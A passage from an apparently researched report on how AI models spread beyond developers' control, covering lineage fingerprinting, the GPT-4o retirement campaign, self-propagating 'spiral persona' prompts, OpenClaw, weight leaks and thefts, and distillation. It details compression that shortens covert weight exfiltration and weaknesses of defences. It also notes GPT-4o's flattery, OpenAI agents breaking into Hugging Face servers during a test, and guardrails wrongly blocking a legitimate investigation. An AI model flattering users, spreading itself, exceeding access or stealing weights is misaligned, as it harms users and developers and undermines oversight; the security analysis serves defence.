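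A model's weights contain evidence of its parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir use samples of a model's weights as a fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprints of possible parents. Their method had excellent results in a very small test, with 15 published models and eight candidate base models. It found the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it raised no false alarms. It also estimated the proportions of one merge to within 0.011 of the published values.

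Similarity alone can show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the order using a third model from the same family, called a witness. The method treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension for every weight, so fine-tuning moves a model some distance in some direction. Two people who fine-tune the same parent on different data usually move it in almost unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to its two children are about 90 degrees apart. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are much more similar, only 45 degrees apart if both children moved equally far. At each of the two models in question, the method measures the angle between the directions to the other model and to the witness. It takes the model with the wider angle as the parent.

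Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The cosine is ρ at the parent and (λ − ρ) ÷ √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ) at the first child. With unrelated changes of equal size (ρ = 0, λ = 1), the two cosines are 0 and 0.71. In real language models, Li and colleagues measured averages of 0.02 and 0.55. The rule gives the right answer as long as ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the first child changed much less than the witness, or if both had very similar training.

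Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models from 16 families. It identified the parent in 95.3% of cases with one witness and in 99.4% with all available witnesses. It was less accurate at telling a parent and child from two siblings (82.4%, averaged over the two types of pair). The correct answers came from Hugging Face's labels, so the test mostly measures how well the rule agrees with uploaders who declared a parent. Another method has to identify the family first. Li and colleagues have not shown that the rule works on complicated lineages or when someone disguises a model's origin.

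A model's parent can also be sought without the weights, though less successfully. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) uses the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign a higher probability to that task's training texts, and its descendants keep part of this gain. A model should therefore show a gain on one task relative to its parent and on two relative to its grandparent. If it instead shows a loss on a task relative to another model, that model is probably its descendant or on a different branch. A program scores every possible pair this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

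Ogawa and colleagues tried this on 25 trees of seven or nine models they had made themselves. The program named the right parent for 74% of the models when it had the actual training texts, but for only 56% when it had similar texts from outside the training data. Calling every model a child of the base model would have been right 32% of the time. They also assumed that the base model and the full list of training tasks were known, and that no model was missing from the tree.

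A generation will often be missing on Hugging Face, because people may publish only the last of several private versions. The program must still choose a parent for every model and may pick a grandparent or a sibling. Comparing weights doesn't remove this problem. A grandparent should look much like a parent under the geometry that Li and colleagues describe, so their method can show which of two models is the ancestor without ruling out another model in between. A missing generation doesn't change the total size of a base model's family, but it could lead to the wrong fine-tunes being credited as the ones other people chose to build on. Selection within a family would show in those choices.

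### A fairer comparison

The counts so far show that people build heavily on a small number of models, and that the leading families are generally capable, easy to obtain and available in sizes that are cheap to run. The counts don't show how much of this is due to usefulness. Researchers could test this better by choosing models of about the same size, with the same licence and from the same month, and measuring their quality in blind comparisons at release, before any had become popular. Six months later, they would count the derivatives of each model, including undeclared ones but not those that nobody uses. When measuring use, they would count each user at most once a day to reduce the effect of automatic downloads.

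Comparing models from the same developer would also help to separate quality from fame. If descendants depended mainly on the developer's fame, its weaker models should have nearly as many as its stronger ones. Two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI allow a rough version of this comparison. GLM 4.7 and GLM-5 both have more than 250 billion weights, but GLM 4.7 never reached 1 on Lambert and Brand's measure of relative adoption, while GLM-5 was at about 20 after a month. Neither size nor the developer's name can easily explain the gap. However, the measure is based on downloads rather than derivatives, the two models came out at different times, and GLM-5 may have had more publicity.

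Hugging Face could test the effect of publicity by randomly varying which of several new models it shows first to each visitor. If the order on the page affected the number of derivatives more than the blind ratings did, a large family would mainly be a sign that many people had seen the model.

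## Do users keep and spread AI systems without the developer's help?

Hugging Face's records don't cover closed models, and people who use these models have no copy to run when the developer withdraws them. They can still protest, save their conversations and instructions, or move to software they run themselves. Thousands of people did each of these between spring 2025 and summer 2026.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

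GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs GPT-4o's history from OpenAI's records. The last date in the table comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| Later in August 2025 | Restored it for paying subscribers |
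| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the last access in ChatGPT, which business and education customers had through their custom chatbots |

OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours in August, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Other accounts say it took days. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) gave no date for GPT-4o's return but explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

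According to the same notice, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day by January 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, a figure that may be too low. The 0.1% also seems to be a share of all users, including those with free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share among those who could was probably higher.

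Two studies examined what the protesters wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. These figures include the 6% that did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories. All 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the results describe active campaigners better than they describe GPT-4o's users in general.

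Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In about 23,000 of the posts, users gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two. Trust or a continuing relationship came up in 37% of those 23,000 posts, the model's manner and the quality of its answers in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. Personal support with particular activities or a history of working together came up in only 11%.

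In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they asked it to restore GPT-4o or keep it available. Users asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the weights, in only 976 posts (3.5%). These numbers are provisional because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has so far compared its sorting with a human reader's only for the reasons, not the demands, on a sample of 200 posts.

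Few campaigners wrote about moving to another service. Lai suggests that many thought of their companion as inseparable from the model. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If users see it that way, no rival chatbot can replace the companion, however capable, and their only option is to pressure the company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some other users tried to rebuild GPT-4o by setting up their own versions on their computers, using the API and training them with the original. They may have written chat programs that send messages to GPT-4o through the API, which would give them the real model, but only for as long as OpenAI permits. Or they may have trained another model on GPT-4o's answers, which would produce an imitation that they may be able to keep.

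The first method, using the API, soon became less attractive. The API had offered ChatGPT's own version of GPT-4o under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI removed it four days after the retirement. According to Wu, the newest fixed version still on offer dated from November 2024. OpenAI had changed the model several times since then, so even people who kept paying for the API lost the GPT-4o they had talked to in 2025.

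OpenAI also kept users' old conversations and custom chatbots and connected them to newer models, so users could continue from the same text with different weights, which is roughly the opposite of copying a model.

Attachment explains the campaign better than practical usefulness does, though the two are hard to separate when people use a chatbot for comfort. GPT-4o was also prone to flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. The protests kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months. They may also have influenced its successors, since OpenAI says users' feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add settings for warmth. But OpenAI decided which traits to carry over, and many campaigners found the results cold. The protests never gave anyone outside the company a copy of the weights.

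### Personas that travel as text

Some users had been copying their companions into other chatbots for months before GPT-4o's first removal. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lopez (2025) reports looking through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand, partly because she didn't want to rely on an AI to investigate AIs. She later said that she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in all. She found only a few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts, and her search could not include people who kept their experiences private.

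The cases had much in common. Around April 2025, users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened" as a character with its own name. Many then posted messages on its behalf, which they wrote with the AI at first and later left almost entirely to it. The messages dwelt on consciousness, recursion and especially spirals, so Lopez calls the characters spiral personas. She considers a persona parasitic if it harms its user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, while the user helps it spread. She judges most of them parasitic, but she also found some that were harmless and some that seemed to have helped their users.

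Users spread the personas with two kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to bring out such a persona in anyone's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. A spore is a longer collection of information about one persona, which lets a user continue with it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people made spores for themselves, though some published them. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as writing spores or spreading seeds.

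A language model continues the text it is given, so a description of a character makes replies in that character's voice more likely. The user saves the description, perhaps with some old conversations, and pastes it into a chat with a new model. The new model replies in a similar manner, and the user can add its best replies to the file. The new model also fills in whatever the description leaves out, so the character may gradually become a different one with the same name.

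One of Lopez's readers reported that a short string of symbols brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, which all come from different companies. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character. However, the reader said they had been in an altered mental state for months at the time, and nobody else compared the results.

A model can also pick up a persona from its training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) studies Sydney, the character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot became known for in early 2023. The researchers generated 378 texts with each of 12 models, and for some texts they evoked the character just by putting "You are Sydney" before the request. Most of the models were newer than Sydney and could know the character only from what people had published online. Their versions of Sydney were partly based on other people's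 stories and comments, and the researchers warn that they may not closely match the original. Lopez found that many of the texts users posted about spiral personas were explicitly meant to enter future training data in the same way.

Text can reproduce without anyone wanting it to. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues had language models exchange messages only with themselves or one another. Over time, this tended to produce prompts that made any model receiving them reply with something similar. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), which is about ideas that spread among AI agents, the agents often wrote about resonance, mirrors and themselves as carriers of memory, much as spiral personas do. But these themes were already in the starting prompts, so the agents may have just repeated what they read.

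In such experiments, a program passes the messages along. On Reddit, people did this, and CivAI records one of them joking that "We are being used as copy and paste bots". Whether anything was using them is disputed. Lopez's main evidence that the personas had their own goals is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same few themes. Some were upset to discover that others had published "their" insights.

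But Lopez traces the vast majority of these cases to GPT-4o and suspects an update of 27 March 2025, shortly before the sudden rise. Every user of a model talks to an instance of the same weights, so similar conversations should produce similar ideas even if no persona is trying to spread. Users also read one another's posts, which could spread the ideas without any plan on the AI's part.

Lopez accepts that a word like "trying" may not apply to the personas, although she has become more inclined to use it. She points out that it is hard to find evidence better explained by an AI acting on its own goals than by a person acting on theirs, even a person who isn't especially determined. Her best guess is that the pattern is mostly emergent, meaning that texts that happened to get passed on became common, though nobody designed them to spread.

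Several readers preferred simpler explanations. One argued that people who believe they have met a conscious being in trouble naturally try to help it, and that posting its messages is mistaken altruism. On this view, calling the texts parasites is like calling Christianity a text that infects people, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the sense of being special that the chatbot had encouraged. Other readers pointed to mania, or to users steering the conversation towards mysticism themselves.

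These explanations are probably right about why individuals copied the texts, and they are compatible with selection. If readers are more likely to pass on a message that claims to come from a suffering mind, such messages will become more common whether or not the claim is true. This selection happens through people's choices, but nobody has to choose the overall result.

*Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, tries to make the idea testable. It treats the pattern of text as the thing that reproduces and the persona as its symptom, so a friendly persona could belong to a harmful pattern. Different routes of spread should then favour different traits. A persona that depends on a long private relationship does best if its user stays well, whereas one that spreads through public posts depends on the user only until the posts are published. The essay predicts that distinct types will develop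 for different routes and audiences. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. However, with few users and days or weeks between copies, there may have been too few generations for distinct types to develop.

Lopez noticed the phenomenon slowing in August 2025, which she attributes to GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT. In the comments she said it was still growing, but more slowly. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that the personas depended heavily on one closed model even though users could take the text anywhere. Attachment and belief seem to have driven the copying. The novelty of a chatbot that remembered past conversations, as ChatGPT did from April 2025, may also have helped.

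### An assistant on the user's own computer

People who saved a persona as a spore had to paste it into each new chat. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant, automatically loads a persona description from files on the user's machine. The developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It works through messaging apps that people already use, and can manage a calendar, summarise email and send reminders.

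OpenClaw is a harness, and the download doesn't include a language model. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models it can call. The rest of the assistant is mostly text files, which *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined as possible evidence for investigators.

| Part of an installed copy | What it holds |
|---|---|
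| IDENTITY.md | The assistant's name, picture and type of creature |
| SOUL.md | Its personality, principles and safety limits |
| TOOLS.md | Details of the user's own setup, such as the names of other computers |
| HEARTBEAT.md | Tasks that it carries out at intervals without a new request |
| Skills | Instructions for particular jobs, sometimes with a program attached |

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the assistant's memory is stored on the same machine, in files that a person can read. Someone who copies all of this to another computer also copies the persona, its history and its skills. They can also keep everything and switch to a different company's model, although the assistant may then behave differently. A model's developer can cut off the user's access to the model but cannot remove the files.

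It is hard to say how many people have installed OpenClaw because most copies run out of sight on private machines. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 copies exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. The search looked for control pages with two of the software's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. It could not detect copies set up privately, as recommended, so the true total was probably far higher. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* places most of the visible copies in the United States, followed by China and Singapore, with about 30% on servers rented from the Chinese company Alibaba.

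At the other extreme, *Agents Unleashed*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 2 million visitors and "millions of installations" within a few days. Both figures can be right only if nearly every visitor installed the software or some people installed it repeatedly. The installation figure is best treated as hype until someone explains how it was counted.

GitHub, where Steinberger publishes the code, has more precise numbers, but they measure something else. On 15 February 2026, Willison counted 196,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. By 26 August there were about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The project also had about 81,000 forks, which are copies of the source code in other people's accounts. A fork survives if the original disappears, but its owner may never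 have run it.

The growth in OpenClaw's stars is consistent with early novelty followed by steadier interest. OpenClaw became popular in late January, so most of the first 196,000 stars probably arrived within a few weeks. The next 192,000 took 192 days, or 1,000 a day. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for skills. The number in OpenClaw's public registry nearly doubled in 91 days during the first half of 2026, but by the end of the study people were adding fewer each month than at the spring peak. Work on the main program had also slowed.

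Practical usefulness must account for some of the copying, since an assistant that handles email saves people time and a saved persona doesn't. The large number of new skills is weaker evidence that usefulness drives copying, because most had attracted little visible interest. The top 10% of skills received 47% of all downloads, and 78% had no stars or comments. Xiong and Zhang also found that 85% of the skills they could read showed signs of requiring sensitive access, for example to files or passwords. Automatic checks are of limited help in spotting dangerous skills. Three security scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had examined.

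People did nearly all of the copying described so far. They installed the assistant, forked its code and wrote similar programs in other programming languages. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) describes prompts, skills and tools circulating among these projects. Skills are a partial exception. Anyone can upload one to the registry, and *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill, Find Skills, lets an assistant find and add others without being told which ones to choose. The user still decides whether to install Find Skills, and the assistant gains new abilities this way without making a second copy of itself.

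## How have model weights left their developers' control?

None of the people who saved a persona or installed OpenClaw obtained the weights of a closed model. With the weights, they could have kept running the model, and altered it, whatever the company decided. Developers have lost control of weights by publishing them, by giving them to people who passed them on, and through a break-in.

### Published weights

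Deliberate release is by far the most common route. A developer who publishes weights gives up the ability to see how people use them. Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, so the company was able to ban and report accounts that had used it in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News points out that such oversight is much harder when an open-weight model runs on someone else's hardware.

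Many companies accept this because they want to use and adapt open models themselves. In July 2026 more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Anthropic did not sign. The letter argued, among other things, that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models that month to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had entered its servers during a test. The guardrails of advanced closed models had wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked part of it.

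Some developers send weights only to selected researchers or customers. They depend on every recipient to keep the files private, and this has failed at least twice.

### Leaks by researchers and customers

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The weights presumably came from an approved researcher, but the person's name never became public.

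Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this did little good because many people already had the files. It went on giving researchers access. That same month the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that could run a quantised version of the leaked LLaMA on a laptop. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including commercially. The leak led to the first Llama derivatives, but most of those that researchers counted in later years descend from weights that Meta released itself.

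The other leak was of a language model called Miqu, which an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in late January 2024. It attracted attention because it seemed to come close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model. He said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of it. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit the company, but Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face take the files down. Other users soon converted the files back to a format suited to further training and merged them into larger models.

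According to Mensch, Mistral had made this model by training Llama 2 further. Meta had released Llama 2's weights publicly, Mistral kept the weights of its derivative private, and the leak made those public too.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, counts one definite leak, and possibly a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of a model that was then among the best. It cites press reports about LLaMA and Miqu but does not specify which case is uncertain. Miqu is the weaker candidate, because Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of its developer, Mistral, described it as an old model.

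### The break-in at NovelAI

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style images. It added image generation on 3 October 2022 and suffered a data breach on 6 October. The leaked material included its source code and image model. This is the clearest public case of outsiders taking a closed model's weights, though NovelAI was a small company and its model was derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image generator.

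The company tried to stop the copying with copyright notices. Hugging Face lists one from 22 November 2022 in its public log. Eight days later the company sent another to GitHub (2022), which published it. That notice concerns a user who had posted links to the leaked software and part of the company's server code. The company said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. It also listed 23 forks of the user's project. The project's name contains "lowvram", which suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory, so people were apparently adapting the stolen model to cheaper hardware within two months of the breach.

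The stolen weights may also have spread through merges. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base for this model?*, a user asked the maker of another image model because they wanted to avoid accidentally fine-tuning leaked weights. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have been in one of the models they merged. They couldn't confirm this because they had forgotten which models they had used. They promised to avoid leaked models in the next update but didn't want to rebuild the current one because of the expense. Takedown notices can't be used against merged models that contain leaked weights until someone identifies them.

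In August 2024 NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model under a license for research and personal use. NovelAI does not mention the breach on the model's page or identify the model as the stolen one. If it is the same model, anyone determined to get the weights could have done so nearly two years earlier.

### Incidents that did not involve weights

Headlines from 2025 and 2026 describe several incidents as leaks or thefts of AI models, but press reports from those years don't appear to include a confirmed theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights.

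In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before a wider release. A few members of a private chat group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relates Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was located. Their guess was helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

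The group could reportedly send requests to Mythos and was still doing so when the report appeared, but nobody reported that the group had copied the weights. Anthropic could end this access by closing accounts or changing the system, whereas the group would have kept any copy of the weights. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and that such a breach was bound to happen. He also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing from how easily a chat group had got in.

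On 31 March 2026, a few weeks before the Mythos case, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its harness for programming. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) attributes this to an error in packaging the software. The code showed how Anthropic's engineers get a model to work as an agent. However, according to Futurism's *Rules For Thee*, Anthropic said the leak exposed neither customers' data nor the model's weights.

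Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of its leaked AI coding tool removed from GitHub. One programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and these versions remained available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. This was possible because source code is readable and shows how each part of a program works. Model weights can't be read this way, so the nearest equivalent for a model is distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs.

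Many reports of "model theft" are also about distillation, which leaves the original weights where they are. In the OECD's headline, "theft" refers to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six firms based in China of doing this to American models. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* doesn't mention any loss of weights.

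The lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence of good security than it may seem. A company can fail to notice a theft, or notice it and keep quiet where no law requires a report. NovelAI's loss became known because the files appeared online, but a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to publish what it had taken.

### Five levels of protection

RAND studied how a developer could prevent such thefts. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from national security agencies. They identified 38 ways to get at the weights, ranging from using stolen passwords to bribing employees. They usually included a method only if it had worked in a real attack on some computer system. They also accepted methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and some state techniques that several experts knew about but couldn't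 document publicly.

The study then defines five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
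| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

RAND concentrated on weights because they are more valuable and easier to guard than other parts of an AI company's work. They contain the combined results of the data, computing and research that went into a model. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture and can remember it, whereas frontier weights take up terabytes and most employees only need to send the model questions or run tests on it. From level 3 upwards, the study therefore recommends interfaces that let people use the weights without copying them.

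Customers expect a commercial model to answer at any hour, so a company can't keep its weights on a machine with no outside connection, as it could with a backup. RAND warned in 2024 that if AI systems improved quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

Leading developers have since made some specific commitments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including approval by a second person for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic intended these to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It explicitly did not claim that they would stop states or the most sophisticated insiders, which puts its stated aim near RAND's third level. Google DeepMind's safety framework from February 2025 recommends higher RAND levels for models that could speed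 up or automate AI research. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a plan for a future model doesn't show how well a company protects its current one.

### How compression shortens a theft

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the files are so large. A model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 3.6 TB, which would take eight hours to send over a 1 Gbit per second line. If a thief can use only a small part of the normal traffic, the transfer may take months, during which someone may notice it.

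A thief could shorten this time by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an attacker who has already broken into a server and has to hide the weights in its ordinary traffic. Ordinary quantisation has to leave a model that runs well straight away. A thief can compress much further and repair the damage after the theft by training the model again. The time needed and the chance of escaping detection follow from two formulas:

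days needed = size of the compressed weights ÷ data the thief can remove per day

chance of escaping detection = (1 − chance of detection per day) ^ days needed

The study applies them to a model of 1.8 trillion weights and assumes that the thief can compress it 32 times. How much data can leave unnoticed depends on what the service normally sends its users, since video or speech takes far more data than text. The study's assumptions, with the values most favourable to the thief, give these times:

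| What an average user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| Ten pages of text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | Under 5 hours |

The study assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, the thief in the second row would escape detection 89% of the time without compression and more than 99% of the time with it, so compression makes little difference. If the chance of detection were 1% per day, compression would raise the thief's chance of escaping detection from 31% to 96%. Compression therefore helps a thief most against a company with reasonably good monitoring. The formula leaves out the possibility that a thief who moves more data is easier to notice, and that the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines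 could raise an alarm.

The evidence for such strong compression comes from small models. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, and then trained it on a billion tokens to recover lost performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 32-fold compression in the table, the score fell to 48.4.

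The method worked less well on a model with 7 billion weights, perhaps partly because it received only a twentieth as much repair training. At 1.5 bits per weight, the model's score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 (guessing would give about 25). The researchers nevertheless suggest that large models could be easier to compress, and that one with 70 billion weights could perhaps be made as much as 160 times smaller. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. A 14-fold reduction is plausible for a thief prepared to repair the model, but for frontier models the higher figures are speculation.

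Thieves would also gain less from compression than these ratios suggest if the company already stores its weights compressed. According to Brown and colleagues, companies often run models at a half or a quarter of their original size. Shrinking such a file to a sixteenth of its 16-bit size would make it only four to eight times smaller than the file the company stores.

The paper considers several defences:

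- Strict upload limits, which allow out only as much data as customers need. Compressing the answers lowers this amount further. A limit half as high doubles the time a theft takes.
- Separate machines for images and speech. If the servers that hold the language model's weights never send anything bulky to the outside, a thief is back in the first row of the table.
- Training that makes weights harder to compress. In the experiment this made the compressed weights only 3% to 10% larger.
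- Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo much of this.
- A watermark, which is a pattern in the weights that records where and when the company stored that copy.

Brown and colleagues favour the watermark because it takes about a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived a short round of fine-tuning. They did not test whether someone who knew about it could remove it. Even a perfect watermark can only show which copy was stolen after the theft, and only if the company can examine the stolen weights. Upload limits seem the better first defence because they delay every theft over the network and don't depend on finding the thief. They don't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a disk, which the study doesn't consider.

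### Who would want stolen weights

Running a stolen frontier model takes a lot of hardware, though less than training one. At 4 bits per weight, the 1.8-trillion-weight model in the study would need at least 12 chips with 80 GB of memory each to hold it. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A criminal group could rent enough chips for its own use, but serving millions of customers would take far more. A thief who had compressed the weights heavily would also have to pay for training to repair them.

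That makes resale to the public a poor business. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, Banerjee argues that even a state such as Russia couldn't compete with OpenAI on price, because it has fewer chips and fewer users to spread its costs over. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth much if open-weight models are only a few months behind. Someone able to steal the weights would probably also have taken many of the company's research secrets, and might value those more.

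The people with the strongest reasons to steal weights want to use a model in ways its developer wouldn't allow, or before anyone else can. With the weights, they could remove the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons research without being monitored. RAND also emphasises that a thief could use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Banerjee sees the most value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, since a country that was behind could use it to catch up. Such a model would be useful to a thief long before it had customers, so companies may need security most before release, when outsiders can't yet judge what the model is worth.

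Such a thief would probably make few copies. The stolen model is worth more while rivals don't have it, and a government that published it would reveal the theft and damage its relations with other countries. Banerjee also mentions activists who might steal a model to publish it, though he considers them much less capable than states. If they succeeded, the number of copies would depend on how many people wanted the model and could run it, as it did with LLaMA.

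## Can a model be copied through its answers alone?

Distillation trains one model, which researchers call the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. It needs only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. To steal a model's weights, someone has to break into a company's computers or get help from an insider.

### How distillation works

A developer starts with a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, exam questions or requests from real users. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers. It usually throws out the poor ones, for example programs that fail their tests, and trains the student to reproduce the rest one token at a time. The student has usually already learned to write from ordinary text, and the teacher's answers give it examples of tasks done well.

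A developer that runs the teacher on its own machines can record more than the text. At each position in an answer, the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn from all of them. Training then reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

loss = − sum over all positions t and tokens v of P(v, t) × log Q(v, t)

P(v, t) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and Q(v, t) is the student's probability for the same token after the same preceding text. The loss is lowest when P and Q are equal for every token at every position.

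Customers of a closed model mostly get just the text, so only the tokens that the teacher actually wrote can enter the sum:

loss from text = − sum over all positions t of log Q(token the teacher wrote, t)

Suppose the teacher model is describing tomorrow's weather, and its probabilities for the next word are 60% for "sunny", 30% for "cloudy" and 10% for "wet". A student model trained on the full probabilities learns all three figures from one example. If the student sees only a recorded answer containing "sunny", it learns to make "sunny" more likely and every other word less likely, but not that the teacher gave "cloudy" a higher probability than "wet". Many samples of the next word at the same point would reveal the proportions, and the average loss from training on text would then equal the loss from training on the full probabilities. But long answers soon diverge from one another, so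 the developer has only one sample for most positions and needs far more answers to train the student equally well.

One advantage of training the student on the teacher's text is that the two models can divide words into tokens differently. Comparing their full probabilities is straightforward only if both use the same vocabulary.

A customer may also not see the teacher model's reasoning, which is good training material because it shows how to reach a result. Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, partly to make the transcripts less useful for distillation.

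Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute over the past two years has been about distilling a competitor's closed model without permission, often through accounts opened under false names.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

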